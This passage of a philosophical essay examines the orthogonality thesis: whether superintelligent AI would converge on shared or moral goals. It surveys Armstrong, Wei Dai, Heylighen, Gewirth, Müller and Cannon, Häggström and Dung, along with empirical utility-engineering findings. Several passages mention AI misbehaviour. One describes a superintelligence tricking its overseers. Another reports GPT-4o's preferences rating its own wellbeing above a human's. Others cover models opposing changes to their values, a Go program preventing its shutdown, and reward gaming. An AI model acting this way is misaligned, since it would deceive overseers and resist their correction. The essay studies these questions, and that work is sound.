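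The agent can't solve this problem by asking about every possible plan, because there are too many. Heylighen (2026) calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 500 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the agent would still need some way to find the good ones. The oracle therefore has to propose plans as well as judge them. It could do this if the agent asked which plan would make the most paperclips, but then the oracle itself would be searching for ways to achieve G.

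The argument depends on whether the ability to plan can serve different goals. Armstrong says that any superintelligence must be able to devise actions, predict their consequences and choose the best, and that his opponents have to believe only AIs with certain goals can have this general skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, made the same point in a comment on Armstrong's April 2012 post. If Armstrong's opponents were right, he wrote, it would have to be "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their results and selects among them by any criterion except one.

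Wei Dai replied that this sounds implausible when put that way, but that the only practical route to superintelligence might severely limit the goals it could have. People might have to evolve superintelligences, or upload the smartest humans and let them modify themselves. Attempts to build oracles and general planning tools might fail until a superintelligence existed to help. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky because it doesn't require planning to be mysterious. Oracles could be possible in principle but arrive too late to matter. However, the reply supports incompleteness better than convergence, since uploaded humans would start with the full variety of human motives.

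The development of language models has so far gone against Wei Dai's scenario. These models began by answering questions, and developers now build them into programs that let them act. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, note that such agents mostly pursue objectives their users define. Heylighen likewise says that a language model gets its goals from users' prompts and has no drive of its own. The same system can therefore plan a wedding for one user and debug software for another, much as Armstrong expected of an oracle. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but Heylighen points out that this training is difficult and that users can get around it. If capability ruled out harmful goals, the training would be unnecessary. This flexibility may disappear at some higher level of intelligence, but anyone who expects that needs to explain why.

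Armstrong adds several other ways of getting a superintelligence to serve a chosen goal G. A large committee of human-level AIs could check its actions, people could use copies of it that run for only a day, or people could give it goals in a fictional world and trade favours there for advice about the real one. He admits that the committee would fail against an AI capable of tricking or seducing any group of overseers, and that the other two methods may or may not work, depending on the details. He argues that his opponents have to rule out every such method anyone could think of. Even a successful method would show only that people can direct a superintelligence towards G, since its own final goals could be different.

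### Selection pressure

Armstrong found no force that pushes different AIs towards the same goals, but more recent critics have proposed one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality. But it denies that a mind that keeps improving itself would keep such a crude goal. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

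Under the proposed mechanism, a paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that directly values intelligence and keeping its options open avoids these burdens and may win. The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser would pursue intelligence anyway, as a means. The essay grants this, but answers that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up over many rounds of reflection and change.

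This is a real difficulty for the error correction described above, because a stored description of G is useful only if the agent can still interpret it. But the essay gives no estimate of how much the agent would lose. An agent that spends nearly all its effort on gaining power and knowledge, and only occasionally checks what they are for, might lose very little.

One commenter replied that orthogonality concerns the minds that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and that nobody claims all goals are equally likely to win a competition. This is right about the strong form of the thesis on Arbital, which concerns how hard it is for an agent with a given goal to exist. It is only partly right about Armstrong, who also discusses AIs that people could produce by evolution. But his thesis is still about what can exist, so it would hold even if a superintelligent paperclip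 maximiser lost to its rivals after a thousand years.

The most serious problem, which the essay itself raises, is that a system with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because selection between agents would stop if it gained enough power to suppress all rivals. The essay answers that such a ruler would still need great intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants. That is true, but the ruler could become more intelligent and still have no reason to give up a goal such as making paperclips.

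Selection arguments also differ on where selection leads. The essay predicts a drive towards more intelligence, a kind of goal that Armstrong's thesis excludes. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts AIs that are simply good at existing. A commenter under the 2012 draft thought that markets would favour AIs that maximise profit, while human culture would favour human-centred designs. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* raises the possibility that people would delete AIs that misbehaved during a slow period of development and so select for friendly ones, provided the AIs were not deceptive. Each of these outcomes depends on who or what does the selecting, and none follows from intelligence alone.

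### Values learned together with knowledge

Heylighen objects to separating intelligence from values. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, because an animal needs to notice whatever affects its survival. Its values act as filters that pick out the few relevant facts from an overwhelming number. A mind without such filters would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

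Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem by predicting plausible continuations of text. They learn what is plausible from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He puts at zero the probability that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would suggest using human flesh as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

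Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs to know what to ignore, but the filters don't have to be moral. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they have good methods for choosing which moves to examine, and those methods are useful only for winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser would need filters suited to making paperclips. Heylighen is also too confident in his estimate of zero. The Qwen model trained on harmful advice stopped behaving well but remained fluent, so a model can lose the decency it learned from human writing and still keep other things it learned there.

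Armstrong also doesn't need intelligence and values to sit in separate parts of a machine, and his main argument about human-level AIs assumes that they don't. If the two are tangled, changing an agent's goals will be harder and may damage its abilities. That is some evidence for incompleteness, but it doesn't show that all such agents have the same goals.

### Whether capable models prefer the same things

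Mazeika and colleagues have measured something close to convergence in existing models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. From the answers they estimated a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, using the formula

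P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has a mean utility one point higher than y, and both have a variance of 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The researchers represented each model's utilities as a long list of numbers and compared the lists. More capable models had more similar lists, with capability measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The researchers also grouped each model with the four others closest to it in accuracy and calculated how much utilities varied within each group. This variation fell as accuracy rose, with a nearly perfect correlation of −0.976 in the first version of the paper.

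That figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths out differences between individual models and makes the trend look tidier. The models also came from only four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT.

Some of the growing similarity may come from measurement. Weaker models answer less consistently, and random noise makes any two lists of preferences look less alike. Suppose the true correlation between the preferences of any two models is always 0.8. If only 30% of the variation in each list reflects real preferences and the rest is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.24. If the share rises to 90%, it will be about 0.72. The models would seem to converge even though their preferences were equally similar all along. Consistency did differ greatly in the study. The fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices,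 compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the main cause is training on overlapping data. This seems more likely than intelligence leading to particular values, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and for similar work as assistants. The study can't separate the two explanations, since its most capable models were also trained on the most human writing. A better test would compare equally capable models trained on very different texts. The researchers did show that training can change an existing model's preferences. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

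The preferences that emerged are also not what someone expecting convergence on morality would predict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by physical force, as an optimist about convergence would hope.

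Another result bears on Armstrong's assumption that agents want to keep their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers caution that this does not mean today's models actively resist changes to their values. Expressing a preference for keeping one's values in a questionnaire also does not show an ability to preserve them through repeated redesign.

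## Whether a superintelligence would discover morality and follow it

People who expect superintelligent machines to converge on the same goals usually expect those goals to be moral. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know them, as it would know other truths.
3. Anyone who knows what is right has some motivation to do it.
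4. A superintelligence would therefore act morally.

The first premise is moral realism. The third is a form of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation, or a reason, to do it. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, because someone can have some motivation to do the right thing and still do something else. The commenter thomblake, who sketched the argument under Armstrong's April 2012 post, attributed such failures to weakness of will, which a superintelligence would presumably suffer from less than people do. But an agent can also act against a moral motive without weakness of will, because it wants something else more.

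Armstrong thought his thesis worth defending because he found the belief that intelligent machines would automatically be moral surprisingly common among philosophers. The public seems to lean the same way. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of the pilot studies, with 362 and 332 participants, people rated an AI comparable to current ones, read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality, and then rated it again. Those who read that it had become more intelligent rated it as more moral. They also rated it as more dangerous, so they probably did not believe that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. Rating the same AI twice may have led some participants to guess what the researchers were looking for.

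Myers and Everett point out that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, so people who infer a system's morality from its intelligence may be roughly right about today's systems, but for the wrong reason.

### Gewirth's argument and Waser's attractors

The most ambitious argument that Armstrong cites comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to derive morality from the bare fact of being an agent. In outline:

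1. An agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. It cannot achieve its purposes without freedom and some basic well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to take them away.
4. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so it must grant them the same right.

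Gewirth calls the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own, and an agent that rejects it contradicts itself. András Kornai, who works on mathematical linguistics and AI, started from this argument in thinking about the morality of machines.

The third step is the doubtful one. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity and freedom from interference, but it can want these things without thinking that anyone *ought* to provide them. It can plan to stop people from interfering. Gewirth would answer that by claiming no right, an agent accepts that others may interfere, which conflicts with treating its freedom as necessary. But the machine may not need the concept of permission, in which case it need not accept any claim about what others may do. Even if it did contradict itself about rights,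 it could make paperclips just as effectively, so it would be no less intelligent in Armstrong's sense.

Armstrong's other named opponent, Mark Waser, argued in 2008 that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that starts out with certain mild constraints will tend towards them. Even if Waser is right, a superintelligence that starts without those constraints could still have monstrous goals.

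### Armstrong's decision to set realism aside

Armstrong examines neither argument. His 2012 draft didn't mention moral realism, and he told a commenter that naming it would raise "defensive hackles". In the same thread he admitted that he had tried and failed to see things from the moral realists' point of view, though he could do so with believers in God.

The published paper mentions moral realism and gives two reasons for not discussing it. Philosophers disagree about both what realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. Armstrong also considers his own question, which motivations people could actually put into an AI, to be mainly empirical. He hopes that studying machines will show which kinds of agents moral arguments can move. He notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether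 an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. A realist can agree that the missile will explode, since, like his chess computer, it has no concept of people. The dispute is about the ultra-smart bomb, and Armstrong leaves that question open.

In 2012 Armstrong asked his opponents for positive arguments, and Gewirth had already made one in 1978. Instead of answering it, Armstrong lists claims that he says anyone who denies the thesis has to accept: nobody can build an oracle, a superintelligence can always trick its overseers, and an AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake. These consequences should trouble readers who find the realist conclusion merely plausible, but they don't refute Gewirth. If his argument were sound, they would just be surprising facts that follow from it. To refute him, Armstrong would have to reject one of the argument's steps.

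### Bostrom's answers to the premises

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and have no motivation to follow them. Bostrom welcomes this support for the orthogonality thesis but does not want to depend on it, so he gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves.

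Even if an agent's moral beliefs motivate it, a strong enough standing desire might override them. High intelligence might not lead an agent to acquire such beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

The most useful of these answers is that a stronger desire could override moral motivation, because this blocks the realist's conclusion even if all three premises are true. A paperclip maximiser could have some desire to spare people but want paperclips more. To rule this out, the realist would have to hold that moral motivation always outweighs other desires, which is a much stronger claim than internalism requires.

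The suggestion that a superintelligence might lack moral beliefs fits Armstrong's definitions less well. His superintelligence is better than the best human at all or almost all tasks, and if moral questions have correct answers, finding them is presumably one of those tasks. In reply to a similar worry, Bostrom says an agent could be superb at planning and still lack some other faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays, which is the kind of ability Bostrom means by intelligence.

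### The claim that convergence makes AI uncontrollable

In his April 2012 post, Armstrong accepted the realist conclusion for the sake of argument. He argued that if any superintelligence will inevitably converge on the true morality, its makers cannot prevent this and so, in that respect, cannot control it.

The commenter JGWeissman replied that people who believe in convergence welcome this consequence, since they want a machine that finds the true morality without any special effort to make it friendly. Armstrong answered that he knew quite a few philosophers who believed both that a superintelligence would converge and that people could control it, though he declined to name them. His argument works against people who hold both beliefs, but not against a realist who is happy to give up control. Another commenter, Eugine_Nier, observed that even such a realist might want some control at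 first, in case the machine destroyed the earth before it converged.

In the same thread, a commenter called XiXiDu said that makers of a superintelligent oracle would be equally unable to change its answers, since it would always return the correct ones. Another commenter, khafra, agreed that nobody could build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but added that a machine can use its knowledge of arithmetic for widely varying ends. The same mapping software can guide a robot that rescues people or one that hunts them. Moral truths would have to differ from mathematical ones by determining what the machine does with everything else it knows. Armstrong later conceded in the thread that his argument was "kinda neat" but not strong.

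### The objection from philosophical ability

In the best objection in the May 2012 thread, a commenter suggested how knowledge and goals could be linked. Suppose an agent can't improve itself beyond a certain level of intelligence without "philosophical ability", meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise. Suppose also that this ability reliably leads an agent to decide that some particular goal G is the right one. Then every agent above that level will have goal G. The commenter thought nobody knew enough about how philosophy works to rule this out.

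The commenter was almost certainly Wei Dai. Armstrong's reply calls *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* "your post", and *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* lists that essay among its author's earlier writings, along with *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which is by Dai (2019).

Armstrong answered that it would take just as much knowledge to call the possibility likely, and that he wanted to show only that convergence was very unlikely. He also asked what was special about philosophy. If one replaces "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability", the claim that it leads every agent to the same goal loses its appeal. To the argument in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, which he took to be that some ways of reasoning are objectively worse than others and so one may be objectively best, he made three replies:

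- Some systems of mathematical axioms are worse than others because they contradict themselves, but it does not follow that there is a best system.
- Much philosophical progress consists of working out what follows from given assumptions, as in mathematics.
- All the progress seems to concern how to make better decisions given a goal, and none of it concerns how to have better goals.

The last reply is the most damaging, since the objection depends on philosophy improving goals as well as decisions. Dai answered that the two seem to go together. People can use philosophical reasoning both to improve their decision theory, their account of how to choose well, and to choose their goals, while simple artificial agents do neither. A single ability might explain both, and since philosophers dislike arbitrariness, a perfect philosopher might decide that every goal except pleasure and the avoidance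 of pain is arbitrary.

Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had. A paperclip maximiser that knew its own goal would have no reason to replace it just because it was arbitrary. Dai replied that humans have no goals in this strict sense, only habits and vague values, and suggested that evolution might almost always produce agents like us, which could get real goals only through philosophy. This would make convergence more plausible for evolved minds and uploaded humans, but little more plausible for a machine with a definite goal from the start. Dai did not dispute that such a machine would keep its goal, but he still thought "very unlikely" was too strong.

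He was right about that. The objection needs two claims to be true, and someone who gave each an independent one-in-three chance would give both together a one-in-nine chance. That chance is low, but too high to dismiss. Armstrong acknowledged that the argument provided a little evidence and said he would consider including it. The published paper leaves it out and still calls convergence very unlikely.

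Dai has since discussed a different worry in the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, that the philosophical competence of advanced AIs might inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AIs can become very capable without much philosophical ability, although they might still need it at some higher level.

### General and instrumental intelligence

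Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that "intelligence" has two meanings in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises, but think the first requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the second holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument.

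Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program to show why general intelligence might threaten orthogonality. According to the standard argument, the program could look beyond the board and realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would supposedly never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a machine that can work out what is relevant to its situation should also be able to see that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

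Armstrong's main definition treats intelligence as instrumental, so Müller and Cannon grant his thesis for intelligence of that kind. But his definitions of human-level and superhuman AI cover the full range of human tasks, and he expects even a human-level AI to debate the proper role of religion in politics. His machines can therefore discuss what is worth pursuing, so he cannot answer the objection by saying that they are unable to reflect on goals.

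The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that reflection would rarely change it. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips they led to, so it would nearly always keep the one it had. An exception would be if a more powerful AI promised to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changed its goal, and to destroy it if it refused. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

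Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will keep it from believing that it is. Similarly, the Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the program will correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad.

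This answer depends on what "bad" means, and a moral realist will say that it has an objective meaning. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning fails if moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he does not claim to have disproved it. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the combination would rule out.

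Häggström credits Armstrong with a useful way to picture the disagreement. An AI's goal moves through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it, and the two sides differ on where it could stop. Under orthogonality it could stop at most points in the space, while under the Tall Order it could stop only at the true morality. There could also be an intermediate number of stopping points, in which case designers would need to start the AI close enough to a good one. This picture addresses how goals change over time, which Armstrong's 2013 thesis left out because it covers only which agents can exist.

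### Moral knowledge without moral motivation

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung answered both the argument from general intelligence and the argument from realism and internalism. On the first, he says the critics confuse an ability with a goal. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not want to do what they recommend. This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, and it fits Armstrong's definition, under which writing an excellent ethics paper is just another task.

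It is less effective against the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that removing the second would damage the first. If responding to moral considerations includes caring about them, the distinction between ability and goal is not enough to answer him. But Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral. His suggestion would affect what to expect from AIs that learn in a certain way, but it would not refute Armstrong's thesis, which is about what can exist.

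The argument from realism and internalism needs both premises, and each has respectable support. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18% towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the share below the 27% expected if the two views were unrelated.

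Many internalists also claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung grants the stronger claim that moral judgement always motivates, but argues that even this doesn't make a superintelligence moral.

His reason is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might answer every moral question correctly but feel no inclination to act on the answers. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is not sincerely judging anything to be right, and is perhaps only using the word "right" as other people use it. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but the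 superintelligence would still have killed everyone.

The realist argument uses "know" in two senses. If moral questions have correct answers, we have good reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to give them. But internalism links motivation to sincere moral judgement, and the premises don't ensure that a machine that gives correct answers also judges sincerely. A realist could insist that a machine without sincere judgement lacks real moral understanding and so is not fully intelligent. But Armstrong defines intelligence by performance, and such a machine could outperform every human ethicist.

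Dung's reply does not answer the objection from philosophical ability or Gewirth's argument, which relies on consistency and not on a link between judgement and motivation. Dung says that to undermine orthogonality, a critic has to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Dai's hypothesis comes close to this, because it implies that no agent could pass a certain level of intelligence without acquiring goal G. Developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward, even if it does so by moving in circles instead of playing a video game as intended. But Dung does not know whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve complex problems across the real world.
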